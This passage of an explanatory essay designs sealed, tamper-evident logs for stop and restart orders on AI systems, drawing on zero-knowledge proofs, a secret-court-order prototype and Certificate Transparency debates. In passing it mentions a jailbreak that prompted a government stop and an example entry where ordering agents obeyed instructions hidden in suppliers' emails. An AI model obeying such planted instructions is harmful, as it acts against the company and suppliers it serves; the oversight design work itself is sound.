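People who don't know a system's name see only labels. They can still count the entries and notice that the same label appeared on Monday and again on Thursday, which strongly suggests a stop and a restart. Anyone who can guess a name can look it up, so private lookup would hide almost nothing about a famous model like Fable 5.

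The log operator also learns who looks up each system. If a supplier looked up the company's agents on Wednesday, the operator would know that the supplier was suspicious and could warn the company. To avoid this, suppliers could ask for the labels of all their partners' systems once a year and watch for those labels in their own copies of the log.

### Proofs about sealed entries

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. For example, the company might want to show that every resume command among its 30 sealed entries from the past quarter names an earlier stop. Its software would take the entries and their random numbers as secret inputs and the 30 published commitments as public inputs, then produce a short proof that anyone could check against the commitments.

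The statement can reveal too much when the numbers are small. If a company proves on Monday that four of its sealed stops involved stolen keys, and on Tuesday that five did, readers know that Tuesday's entry involved stolen keys. Fixed reporting dates and broad categories help limit what readers can infer.

### Secret court orders on a public ledger

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a working prototype that combines commitments, zero-knowledge proofs and sealed records. It was designed for court orders that let US police obtain a suspect's data from technology companies. Judges often seal these orders so that the suspect doesn't find out. According to Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge whose proposals inspired the design, courts forget many of the sealed orders, and seals meant to be temporary become permanent.

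| Party | What the design assumes | What it posts on the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Follows the procedure, but may forget to unseal | A commitment to each order, and the date its seal expires |
| Police | May forge or alter an order | A commitment to each request for data, and a proof that it matches an order |
| Company | May hand over data it shouldn't | A commitment to its response, and a proof that it supplied only what the order covers |
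| Public | Includes criminals looking for a warning | Nothing |

The police ask a judge for an order. If the judge agrees, the judge posts the commitment and gives the police the order. The police post their own commitment and proof, and send the request to the company. The company checks the judge's signature and compares the request with the commitment on the ledger before handing over any data. When the seal expires, anyone can ask the judge to open the commitment.

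A proof that links a request to one particular order might reveal which judge approved it and when. The police can instead prove that the request matches one of up to 1,000 recent orders, without showing which one.

The courts also publish totals, using a method that lets them add up secret numbers. Each judge splits a number into random-looking shares, one for each of the 12 federal circuit courts of appeals. With three courts instead of 12, it might look like this:

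| | Court A | Court B | Court C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge (7 orders) | 412 | −950 | 545 | 7 |
| Second judge (3 orders) | 88 | 301 | −386 | 3 |
| Total | 500 | −649 | 159 | 10 |

Each court sees only its own column and can learn nothing from it about either judge's number. The courts add up their columns and combine the results to get 10. As long as at least one court keeps its shares secret, the individual numbers stay hidden.

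| Operation | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Storing a proof | 287 bytes, plus the commitments |
| Creating a proof | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Checking that two commitments have the same contents | A few milliseconds |
| Checking a match with one of 1,000 commitments | About a third of a second |
| Adding up numbers from 1,000 judges | Under 20 seconds, once the shares have arrived |
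| Counting how many of about 250 judges exceeded a limit | Tens of minutes |

Frankle and colleagues ran all the parties on a single computer with made-up data, so the last two figures exclude network delays. Even if those delays made the calculations ten times slower, it would hardly matter to a court that publishes statistics twice a year. MIT CSAIL (2018), the laboratory where the researchers worked, quotes Judge Smith as hoping that court administrators would take up the idea, but no court appears to have done so.

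### Would it suit a sealed stop order?

The computation needed for the proofs would not be an obstacle. A stop log has few entries, the proofs for a stop could follow after the machines were off, and a resume command could wait two minutes for its proof. The software would need new kinds of proof, for example that a restart came after the earliest permitted time. Frankle and colleagues built only proofs that someone knows the contents of a commitment or that two commitments match, but they expect other comparisons to be feasible.

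The roles fit less well, because the court design relies on judges to post every order honestly and no judge took part in the June 2026 stop. If the Commerce Department also filled the judge's role, the design would depend on the honesty of the party that most needs checking. A law would have to require a court or another independent body to approve and post each sealed order.

If police and a company conspire, they can post nothing to the ledger. Frankle and colleagues leave that case to the courts, where a judge can demand the ledger entries before accepting the data as evidence. Stop orders seldom lead to a trial, so this check would rarely apply to them. For restarts, an independently run enforcement point could do the judge's job by demanding the log entry before accepting the command.

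Secrecy is also less useful for a stop order than for a wiretap. Keeping a wiretap secret prevents the suspect from avoiding it, but users of a halted system notice as soon as it stops answering. Sealing the stop order can usually protect the reason and the technical details, and perhaps the identity of whoever gave the order, but it can hide the order's existence only if the system has no outside users.

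### An example entry

The table shows how the company might log Monday's stop, using 11 January 2027 as an example date. The entry has two commitments so the company can open one without opening the other.

| Field | Contents | Who can read it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Type and position | Stop command, entry 4 | Everyone, at once |
| System | Ordering agents, all copies | Everyone, at once |
| Time of order | 11 January 2027, 21:14 | Everyone, at once |
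| Signed by | Head of security | Everyone, at once |
| Conditions for restart | Signature of the head of operations; safety test passed | Everyone, at once |
| First commitment | 32-byte hash | Everyone, at once |
| Reason | Agents obeyed instructions hidden in suppliers' emails | Regulator at once; everyone on the disclosure date |
| Warnings received | Two, from a supplier, that afternoon | Regulator at once; everyone on the disclosure date |
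| Disclosure date | 11 April 2027, or when the flaw is fixed, if earlier | Everyone, at once |
| Second commitment | 32-byte hash | Everyone, at once |
| Signer's name, servers and meters, affected suppliers | Sealed | Regulator only |

A supplier can see from this that the agents should be off, who stopped them and what has to happen before they run again. An attacker doesn't learn about the hidden instructions until April, unless the company fixes the flaw sooner. The 90 days are a maximum, and anyone who wants to extend them should have to log the extension and publish the reason.

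Keeping personal names out of the log also helps with privacy law. According to Messeri, the certificate engineers had not resolved what to do when a log has to remove data. Deleting an entry would break the log's proofs. But if the log contains only a commitment, the company and the regulator can delete the name and the random number instead. The hash stays in place, and nobody can recover the name from it.

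### Full publication or sealed entries

The history of certificate redaction supports the case for full publication. In the discussion that Sleevi started, Nick Lamb argued that a ban on redaction was the rule certificate authorities were least likely to get wrong. Lamb expected them to abuse any exception and then claim to have misunderstood it. A few months later, the bank's customers saw error pages. Full names also have uses beyond catching bad certificates. Scheitle and colleagues found more than 126,000 likely phishing names by searching the logs for variations on five well-known services, and redaction might have defeated that search.

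On the other side, Ben Laurie, one of the designers of Certificate Transparency, suggested in the same discussion that domain owners should set their own redaction policies, and could then object when someone hid too much. An AI company has a stronger case for secrecy than most domain owners, because publishing the reason for a stop may show attackers how to harm people who had no say in the decision to publish.

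The June 2026 episode suggests that sealing a few log fields for a short time would be enough. The public knew within hours that Fable 5 was off, which did not require publishing the jailbreak. The jailbreak's details needed protection mainly until Anthropic had a classifier that blocked the technique, and access returned less than three weeks after the stop. By then, there was little security reason to hide the government's grounds for the order. There is even less reason to seal key changes, since the people best able to spot a false key can do so only if they see it.

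Sealing works only if somebody opens the entries on time. An unopened commitment proves only that a company submitted 32 bytes at a certain time, and those bytes may not be the hash of a stop command. A company could also submit two commitments for one stop, one recording the cause as a software update and the other as a theft, and later open whichever suited it.

The enforcement point could prevent the double commitment by accepting exactly one commitment for each command. It could also refuse further resume commands from a company that has missed a disclosure date, although a fine would be safer for a hospital. The company could split the key to each sealed entry among a regulator, a court and an insurer, so that any two of them could open it if the company lost or withheld the contents.

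None of this would force a government to disclose an order it had sealed itself. For secret court orders, Frankle and colleagues suggest that the judge put the commitment's random number in the order, so that the police can use it in their proofs. If every sealed stop order also contained its commitment's random number, the stopped company could open the government's commitment on the disclosure date, and anyone could check that the order was genuine. The law would only have to end the company's duty of silence automatically on that date, so that disclosure would not depend on an official remembering.
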